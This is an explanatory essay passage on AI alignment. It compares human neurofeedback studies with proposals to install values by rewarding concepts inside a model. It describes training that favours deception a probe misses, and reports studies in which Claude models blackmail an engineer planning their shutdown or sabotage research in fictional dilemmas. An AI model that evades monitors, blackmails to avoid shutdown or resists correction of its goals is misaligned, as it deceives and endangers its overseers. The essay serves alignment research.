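The participants learned to produce the target pattern at above-chance levels, and afterwards they were better at recognising the target angle but not the other two. The improvement was significant for images with 6 percent signal and 94 percent noise. The test statistic for those images (*t* = 5.60) implies an average gain in sensitivity of about 1.8 times the standard deviation of the individual gains. This estimate probably overstates the effect, because it comes from the noise level with the clearest result. Six people who took only the two tests did not improve.

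People who produced the pattern more also improved more, with a correlation of 0.87. With ten participants, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.53 to 0.97. The correlation also partly reflects the length of training, because the researchers added up the decoder's output over all trials. Using the average output instead gave a correlation of 0.74.

None of the participants guessed what the disc meant, and they did no better than chance when asked which angle they had trained on. Reward therefore strengthened a pattern's connection to what it already represented, even though the participants didn't know what that was.

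### Making grey stripes look red

Amano, Shibata and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to Associate Orientation with Color in Early Visual Areas*, tried to link the pattern of brain activity for red to vertical stripes. They fitted a decoder that distinguished red from green stripes with about 70 percent accuracy. Then, over three days, 12 people looked at grey vertical stripes while trying to enlarge a disc, whose size depended on how "red" their activity in V1 and V2 was according to the decoder. The participants saw no colour during training, and none reported having red in mind.

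Afterwards, they judged whether faintly tinted stripes were red or green. At a tint that looked neutral on diagonal stripes, they called vertical stripes red significantly more than half the time (*t* = 3.70, or about 1.1 standard deviations). Vertical stripes had to be slightly green to look neutral. The angle of the stripes had no such effect on six people without the training. The trained group still showed the effect three to five months later.

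Vertical stripes had become a new trigger for the colour judgement. Similarly, the toxic persona feature in GPT-4o became active on everyday questions after fine-tuning. The evidence is less direct for the brain study, because the researchers tested perception afterwards and did not check whether grey vertical stripes still produced the red pattern in V1 and V2.

After the training, horizontal stripes also tended to look green, though nobody had paired them with anything. Associating vertical with red would not alone cause this. Amano and colleagues suggest that because the decoder measured red relative to green, training shifted the balance between neurons for the two colours. A reward based on a difference of means could cause a similar problem in a language model, since it also depends on the contrast the researcher chose.

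Later studies used the method for other targets. *Unconscious Manipulation of Conceptual Representations with Decoded Neurofeedback Impacts Search Behavior* (2024) paired patterns for concepts such as dogs with Japanese characters that meant nothing to the participants. In *Multivoxel neurofeedback selectively modulates confidence without changing perceptual performance* (2016), people learned to produce patterns associated with high or low confidence, and their confidence in a visual task changed. This is a milder version of what happens when trainers reward a language model for certainty, though the participants' accuracy did not change.

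### Doubts about the human results

The most important criticism is that the measured pattern may not have caused the change in perception. *Can neurofeedback provide evidence of direct brain-behavior causality?* (Kvamme, Ros and Overgaard, 2022) points out that feedback reinforces whatever activity comes shortly before the reward. Activity elsewhere in the brain could produce the measured pattern and also change perception. *Incepting Associations* (deBettencourt and Norman, 2016), a commentary on the colour experiment, notes that dense connections between brain regions make it hard to isolate any one region's role.

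The original researchers anticipated this. In the experiment on angles, activity in other visual, parietal and frontal areas explained less than 5 percent of the variation in the decoder's output during training. Angles could be decoded from those areas when people looked at real stripes, so the test could have detected their involvement. The colour experiment gave a similar result. This makes V1 and V2 the most likely location, but other areas could have contributed in a form the test missed. Kvamme and colleagues still consider feedback in which people don't know what they are training the strongest case for a causal effect.

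Sample size and independence are also concerns. Cortese, Tanaka and colleagues (2021), in *The DecNef collection*, say that only a few research groups have been able to run such experiments. Many of the same people worked on the studies of angles and colour, and the researchers who ran the colour study hold patents on the method. The best-known later studies apply the method to new targets, such as fear and confidence, so they support the method in general more than the original results. Some of this later work used double-blind procedures, which the two early experiments did not report.

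Not everyone learns to control the pattern. *Whole-brain causal connectivity during decoded neurofeedback* (2024), which pooled data from five experiments, says that the differences between successful learners and those who struggle remain poorly understood. *A systematic review of fMRI neurofeedback reporting and effects in clinical populations* (2020) concludes more broadly that studies of fMRI neurofeedback in patients tend to overstate their results. It cites a meta-analysis that found an average effect of 0.59 standard deviations on control of brain activity but only 0.37 on clinical measures.

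### Brains and gradient-trained networks

The language-model method closest to these experiments is to reward the model with a detached score from a frozen probe that reads its activations during training. In both cases, the learner receives only a reward, with no gradient from the probe or decoder. But a detached score affects a language model's activations only indirectly, through the words the model chooses. Brain activity varies even when a person does nothing, so a reward can reinforce a pattern without any outward behaviour.

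Brains and artificial networks also learn by different rules. Galgali and Mante suggest that monkeys reuse old patterns because it is hard to work out which connection within the motor cortex caused an error, and easier to change the inputs to the motor cortex instead. Backpropagation solves that problem, so a language model may find it easier to create new patterns. The evidence that fine-tuning mostly reuses existing features therefore has to come from language models.

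Training time also matters. The monkeys practiced each new mapping for one or two hours, and Golub and colleagues expect that days or weeks of practice might produce new patterns. The human experiments lasted longer, but their effects were visible only in very noisy images or faint tints. Neither kind of experiment is a good guide to what thousands of updates with a strong reward would do to a concept in a model.

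The human studies of angles and colour also measured what people perceived, not what they wanted. Amano and colleagues made grey stripes look red but didn't test whether anyone came to like red, so their results can't show whether brains update beliefs and desires separately.

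## Installing a value by attaching reward to a concept

Two proposals for aligning advanced AI aim to change what an AI wants without changing what it believes. They would connect its motivation to a concept it already has, such as what its user intends or what makes human lives go well, and leave that concept unchanged.

### Pointing a search at a concept

John Wentworth (2022), in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, calls the first proposal "Just Retarget the Search". Search here means a process that looks for plans to achieve a goal. In a follow-up, *What's General-Purpose Search*, Wentworth gives the example of a route-finding algorithm, which can find a route from Los Angeles to Seattle or between any other two points on the map because the destination is an input. The algorithm can also break the trip into parts, such as Los Angeles to Sacramento, and solve each part the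 same way.

Wentworth makes two assumptions:

- The AI has an internal concept that would serve as a good goal, such as human values or the user's intentions. This relies on some version of the natural abstraction hypothesis, the idea that different learners tend to arrive at the same concepts.
- Training produces a general-purpose search process inside the AI, and its goal can be changed.

With good enough interpretability tools, developers would find the concept and the search process, then make the concept the search's goal. This would solve the inner alignment problem, the risk that an AI ends up pursuing a different goal from the one it was trained on. Developers would still have to choose the right goal. Wentworth expects the user's intentions to be easier than human values to express in the AI's own concepts. He doesn't consider the method robust enough to try on a superintelligence.

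Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, doubts the second assumption. A model that can perform 10¹⁵ operations can't compare 10¹⁰⁰ plans, so it needs shortcuts for deciding which plans to consider, and those shortcuts may suit only its old goal. Another commenter says that changing the chess program Stockfish's goal from winning to keeping as many pawns as possible would mean throwing away its tables of solved endgames. Wentworth replies that many shortcuts depend on the environment and not on the goal. In a maze, the straight-line distance to the exit, ignoring the walls, is a useful guide wherever the exit is. Shah came to accept that an AI could be built this way, but still expected real systems to depend more on specialised shortcuts.

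Changing the goal of a search involves no reward and sends no gradient into the concept, so the concept should mean the same immediately afterwards. But Wentworth expects developers to retarget the search repeatedly during training, so that the AI does not become misaligned before they intervene. If the new goal earns less reward than the old one, further training creates pressure to undo the edit or change the concept the goal points to. Fel and colleagues derive a similar pressure, which rebuilds a deleted feature when the task rewards it.

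### Giving a concept a high value

Steven Byrnes published the second proposal in 2023 and called it a plan for "mediocre" alignment. It is meant for AI that learns roughly as Byrnes thinks the brain does. One part of the AI learns a model of the world and produces thoughts, including plans. Another part, the value function, gives each thought a score called its valence, and the AI acts on thoughts with high valence.

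Byrnes compares the plan to making someone love the moon. Suppose a person you greatly admire tells you the moon is wonderful, and you come to feel the same way. You might then collect pictures of it or volunteer for a lunar mission. In Byrnes's simple model, the valence of a thought is a weighted average of the valences of its parts. If "moon" has a valence of 5, "poster on a wall" has 0, and the moon makes up 60 percent of the thought, a moon poster has a valence of 3. The thought of someone blowing up the moon starts with the moon present and ends with it gone. Byrnes is unsure of the details but suggests that the brain responds to the change, here a drop of 5.

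For an AI, developers would find the activations that stand for "human flourishing" and edit the value function to give them a very high valence. They might set every other valence to zero. Byrnes does not claim to know what the AI would then do, but thinks it could plausibly lead to a future much better than the present. The plan assumes that:

- the AI's value function is separate from its model of the world, and developers can edit it;
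- the AI learns "human flourishing" as a single concept before it is able and willing to resist the edit;
- developers can find that concept and check that it is the right one;
- the concept's valence carries over to plans that involve it, and stays high compared with anything else the AI comes to value.

The last assumption could fail even if the edit works. An AI that valued only human flourishing might neglect to recharge its battery, because it would have to work out each time how recharging helps people. Byrnes would therefore let it learn to value useful steps directly. A step should usually end up with a lower valence than the goal it serves, but the AI's design wouldn't mark it as only a step. The AI might eventually pursue some of these steps at the expense of flourishing.

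### Separate stores for beliefs and desires

The 2023 plan changes the value function once. Developers could instead keep computing a reward from the AI's concept while it learns, but Yudkowsky objects that this teaches the AI to hide from the measurement. Byrnes accepts the objection for language models, but argued in 2026 that it doesn't apply as directly to brains.

People can feel bad because they believe a distant friend is suffering, so Byrnes infers that the brain's reward system must respond to beliefs as well as to sights and sounds. The reward system is similar in this way to a probe that feeds into a reward. *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, an earlier essay by Byrnes, divides the brain into a part that learns during life, which includes the cortex, and a part that evolution mostly specified in advance, which includes the hypothalamus and brainstem and supplies the rewards.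 Byrnes thinks that beliefs and desires are stored in different places within the learning part and are learned from different signals.

In the simplest version, a list of activations *b* represents a thought, and its value is *w*ᵀ*b*, where the weights *w* are the agent's desires. A basic learning rule for desires is

new *w* = *w* + *η*(*r* − *w*ᵀ*b*)*b*,

where *r* is the reward and *η* is the learning rate. Beliefs change by a different rule, which only makes the agent's predictions about the world more accurate.

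Suppose a plan would help people flourish but involves some paperwork, so that *b* = (1, 0.5). The agent starts with desires *w* = (0, 0), and a probe that reads the first activation gives a reward of 1. With *η* = 0.4, the desires become (0.4, 0.2), and the plan's value rises from 0 to 0.5. The plan's activations are still (1, 0.5), so the probe gives it the same score. The agent now also likes paperwork a little, but this preference will fade if paperwork without flourishing gets no reward.

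In a language model trained end to end, the same weights help determine both what a text means to the model and what it writes next, so even a reward with a detached score can change how the model encodes the text. Byrnes's design prevents this, and its belief store keeps learning. A frozen reader keeps such changes from affecting the reward, but the reader's concepts can never improve.

Separate stores would also help with the problem of Dretske's rat, which is that a reward wired to an internal state can't explain what the state means. In Byrnes's design, the reward doesn't have to explain the meaning, because the concept gets its function from helping to predict the world. It would keep that function however the reward changed the agent's desires.

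Language models sometimes behave as if their beliefs and desires were separate. In the honesty experiment by Libon and colleagues, training changed a model's statements under pressure but not its beliefs. Ordinary training doesn't guarantee this separation, however. The sycophancy penalty used by Fel and colleagues, for example, worked mostly by changing the layers that produce the activations.

Developers could try to separate desires from beliefs by letting the reward update only some of the weights. Nobody knows whether a language model has weights that hold its desires but not its beliefs. A cruder version would freeze every layer up to the one the probe reads. The model would then act as its own frozen reader, but those layers could no longer learn anything from the reward, including useful skills.

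### Evasions that arise by chance

Byrnes soon qualified the argument. Suppose the reward for an AI with separate stores penalises any deception that a probe detects. Training would not directly create deception that the probe misses. But if the AI happened to come up with a deceptive plan that the probe missed, the plan would escape the penalty and the AI would become more likely to repeat it. Training could also reinforce a plan that only partly evaded the probe, and then improve it step by step.

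To see how quickly a rare evasion could spread, suppose honest plans earn a reward of 1, detected deception earns 0, and undetected deception earns 2 because it makes the task easier. Training multiplies the probability of each plan by *e*^(θ × reward), then rescales the probabilities to add up to one.

| θ | Honest | Detected deception | Undetected deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 9% | 1% |
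| 2 | 91% | 1% | 7% |
| 5 | 38% | Under 0.1% | 62% |

At θ = 2, the probe has almost stopped flagging deception and honesty has slightly increased, so the training appears to be working. If undetected deception had started at exactly zero, it would have stayed there. Separate stores therefore help by making evasions harder to find, but they don't make them less rewarding. The probe's concept of deception never changes in this example, but it fails to cover one kind of deception.

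Human sympathy shows how an evasion can work when reward depends on beliefs. In *Social drives 1*, Byrnes uses the example of a spider to explain why evolution would build such a reward system. If only the sight of a spider felt bad, a person could feel better by closing their eyes, so the brain needs to produce the bad feeling even when the person only believes that a spider is nearby. Similarly, sympathy extends from a friend who is visibly suffering to one who is suffering far away.

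But sympathy is unpleasant when someone is suffering, which gives people a motive to avoid feeling it as well as a motive to help. Byrnes lists five ways this can happen:

- They avoid thinking about the person.
- They think about the person, but not really as a person, for example by concentrating on a deformity instead of the face.
- They come to see the person as an enemy, whose suffering feels good.
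- They see the person as unimportant, which weakens the feeling.
- They convince themselves that the person is doing fine.

Byrnes asks why people ever pay attention to a suffering friend. Possible reasons include love, anxiety that draws attention back to the problem, and the pleasure of imagining that others would admire their compassion.

Most of these evasions change whether the concept of suffering becomes active and how strongly it affects a person's motives, without changing the concept itself. Someone who looks away from a beggar still knows what suffering is and could recognise it in a photograph. The fifth evasion does involve a false belief, but about one person's situation, not about what suffering means. Testing only whether an AI still understands human flourishing could therefore miss the failure. Testers would also have to check whether the AI notices threats to people when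 it has an incentive to overlook them.

### Choosing the wrong concept

Both proposals depend on finding the right concept. Byrnes suggests looking for activations that occur when someone in a video says "human flourishing", but acknowledges that these might stand for a person saying those words, or saying them in a video. An AI that valued either might fill the world with recordings. Byrnes proposes studying when the activations occur and what they connect to before making the edit.

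Such checks need examples that separate the concept from whatever usually accompanies it, like the pictures of each bird on both backgrounds. For flourishing, the examples would include people who are doing well in situations nobody describes as flourishing, and miserable people whose government says they are flourishing.

Some concepts are harder to check than others. Byrnes prefers "human flourishing" to "I am being helpful and accepting correction" partly because the second refers to the AI's own motives. To find that concept, developers would have to catch the AI being sincerely helpful, but it would act the same way if it were pretending. Another candidate is coherent extrapolated volition, roughly what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer. Byrnes finds this too abstract because it isn't clear which real situations would match it.

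Developers who chose the right concept would still need the right direction for it. Suppose that in the earlier example of two activations, *h* + *n* and *n*, *h* is flourishing and *n* is how much people talk about it. The difference of means points along (1, 0). A value function with those weights would give each thought a value of *h* + *n*, so an AI could raise the value by getting people to talk more about flourishing. The best probe has weights (1, −1), which give a value of exactly *h*. The probe's direction is better here because a value function has to measure the concept rather than remove it.

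### A paper moon

Another objection is that an AI might prefer a version of the concept that is easier to satisfy. For example, an AI that values human flourishing might change itself to believe, falsely, that everyone is flourishing. Byrnes answers by returning to the example of someone who loves the moon. If a villain threatened to blow up the moon, this person wouldn't tape a white paper circle to the ceiling and make themselves believe it was the moon. A plan to do so is itself a thought, and they would judge it by their present values, which concern the real moon.

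One commenter objects that people accept substitutes for what they value all the time. They can't care about a difference they can't perceive, so someone who thinks the moon is a white circle will be satisfied with a paper one. They would also resist correction, because the real moon is much harder to protect and the paper one already counts by their present values. Similarly, the commenter says, some people claim to value peace and harmony but merely avoid conflict, which leaves its causes in place. An agent that judges changes to its goals by its present values would therefore resist improving a shallow goal, just as it would resist corrupting a good one.

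Byrnes replies by separating three problems. Developers may have attached value to the wrong concept, the AI may act on short-term desires against its long-term ones, or it may misunderstand how to get what it wants. All three could happen, but none would mean the AI had chosen to deceive itself. Byrnes also thinks people can value things they can't see, such as the welfare of creatures too far away to observe. The commenter doubts that the three problems can be kept apart, because someone who buys a burrito and is then ill for hours has, in a sense, made all three mistakes.

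Byrnes's answer works against a deliberate plan by an AI that already understands the difference between real and apparent flourishing. It protects less well against many small steps that don't individually look like self-deception. An AI might check good news less carefully than bad news, or spend less time on evidence that people are unhappy. Byrnes's examples of sympathy suggest that people do much the same without deciding to. Separate stores would stop the reward from rewriting the AI's beliefs directly, but its desires would still influence what it looked at and therefore learned.

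Byrnes would want an AI to accept changes to its desires if they are bad and resist changes if they are good, but developers can't arrange this unless they already know whether its desires are good or bad. Byrnes also cares more about what the AI wants now than about what it might want later, because an AI that released a plague and later regretted it would already have done the damage.

### When a concept is revised

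An AI's concepts will also change for good reasons, and Wentworth warns that the AI may lose the chosen goal if it handles such changes badly. In an earlier essay, Wentworth describes a difficulty called the pointers problem. People care about things in their own picture of the world, such as another person's happiness, and not just about what they observe. Those things may not correspond exactly to anything in an AI's picture of the world, or in the world itself. In 2011, Peter de Blanc described a related problem, the "ontological crisis", in which an agent with a goal defined in terms of one model of the world replaces that model with a better one and has to translate the goal. De Blanc proposed matching states of the two models that respond in similar ways to the agent's actions.

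The old concept may not determine the translation. Suppose an AI has only seen lives in which pleasure and freedom go together, and has a single concept of flourishing that covers both. It then learns of a drug that gives people great pleasure but leaves them unable to make choices. The table shows scores from 0 to 10 for two lives under three ways of revising the concept.

| Revised concept | Ordinary good life (pleasure 8, freedom 8) | Life on the drug (pleasure 10, freedom 0) |
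|---|---|---|
| Average of the two | 8 | 5 |
| Pleasure alone | 8 | 10 |
| Lower of the two | 8 | 0 |

All three match on everything the AI had seen before, so no test on familiar cases could have shown which one it would adopt. Byrnes's plan gives developers no control over which one that is, and Byrnes admits that it amounts to hoping for the best. Hase and colleagues found a similar problem in knowledge editing, where a new fact often doesn't determine what else should change.

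A change in what activates a concept is therefore not always damage. If a model learns that lead is poisonous, its harmfulness feature should start to respond to requests for advice on selling toys with lead paint, because the model has learned a fact that makes those requests harmful. But if penalising the feature's score in training stops it from responding to bomb-making instructions that begin with a disclaimer, the concept has been distorted, because those instructions are as harmful as before.

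Researchers could distinguish learning from distortion by training a second copy of the model on the same information without the feature reward. Changes that appear in both copies probably come from what the models learned. Changes that appear only in the rewarded copy, and that increase its reward, are more likely to be distortions. Researchers could also put the new facts in the original model's prompt and check whether it reaches the same conclusion. With the facts about lead in its prompt, the original should also object to the painted toys, but no fact about disclaimers would make it approve of the bomb.

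These checks are less reliable for an agent that gathers its own information, because the reward can affect which facts it finds. They also don't show that a legitimate revision is safe. Even if reward doesn't distort its reasoning, an AI could honestly conclude that flourishing is pleasure alone, and then value pleasure as much as it was trained to value flourishing, which isn't what its developers intended.

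### Do trained values generalise?

Neither proposal has been tried on an AI of the kind it describes. The nearest large-scale evidence comes from companies that train values into language models by more ordinary means. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied how to stop Anthropic's Claude models from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas. In one, a model learns that an engineer is about to shut it down and is having an affair, which the model could use for blackmail. In others, it could sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

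The researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples in which an AI faced a temptation similar to the test and resisted it. This reduced misbehaviour only from 22 to 15 percent. Examples in which the AI also explained its ethical reasons reduced it to about 3 percent, and nearly three times as much of this data reduced it to about 1 percent. The best dataset was quite different from the test, because a user faced the dilemma and the AI gave advice. It worked as well as the largest set of temptation examples while using about one twenty-eighth as much text, and the model trained on it also did best on a broader set of automated tests.

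The content of the advice mattered a great deal. To produce the dataset, Claude rewrote each answer to fit the relevant part of its constitution, the document in which Anthropic describes how Claude should think and act. Without this final rewrite, the misbehaviour rate was 19 percent. In other experiments, Kutasov and colleagues trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well. This reduced blackmail from 65 to 19 percent, although the stories weren't about blackmail. The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning that rewarded harmless behaviour.

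Training directly on situations like the test was less reliable. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained this way and almost never resorted to blackmail, but it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training data. Feature rewards could have the same problem. If developers use similar examples to find a concept, reward it and test the result, they could get an excellent score without having installed a general value.

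There were also signs that the models had attached the new values to a character. Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more when the story gave the AI a name other than Claude. Models trained on the constitution also answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what they themselves think. A model may therefore learn what a good AI would value without fully adopting those values. In Byrnes's design, this would be a success for the belief store but only a partial success for the store of desires.

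Results since then have been mixed. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents devise training methods for ten problems, such as deception and sycophancy, one at a time. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not trained against, in simulated conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. But Lindsey (2026), writing for Anthropic's interpretability team in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

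These findings are compatible. Kutasov and colleagues found that some kinds of training generalise much better than others, and they selected the best after many attempts. Chen and colleagues worked on failures that existing benchmarks can measure. Lindsey gives an overall judgement from a team that investigates what goes wrong in practice, including in newer and more capable models. This judgement covers many cases that a successful experiment leaves out, but it is not an experiment and doesn't measure how often training fails.

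None of this work tests a reward attached to a feature. Kutasov and colleagues trained mainly on text, and the rewards in their reinforcement learning did not come from a probe of the model's own concepts. They measured behaviour, so their results don't show whether Claude's concept of honesty, for example, kept its meaning or only gained more influence over what Claude does. A direct test could train three copies of a model on the same examples, one with a feature reward from a frozen reader, one with an ordinary reward for good answers, and one on explanations of why those answers are good. Researchers would then compare the copies on unfamiliar dilemmas, and steer each along the concept to see whether the steering still had the same effects.
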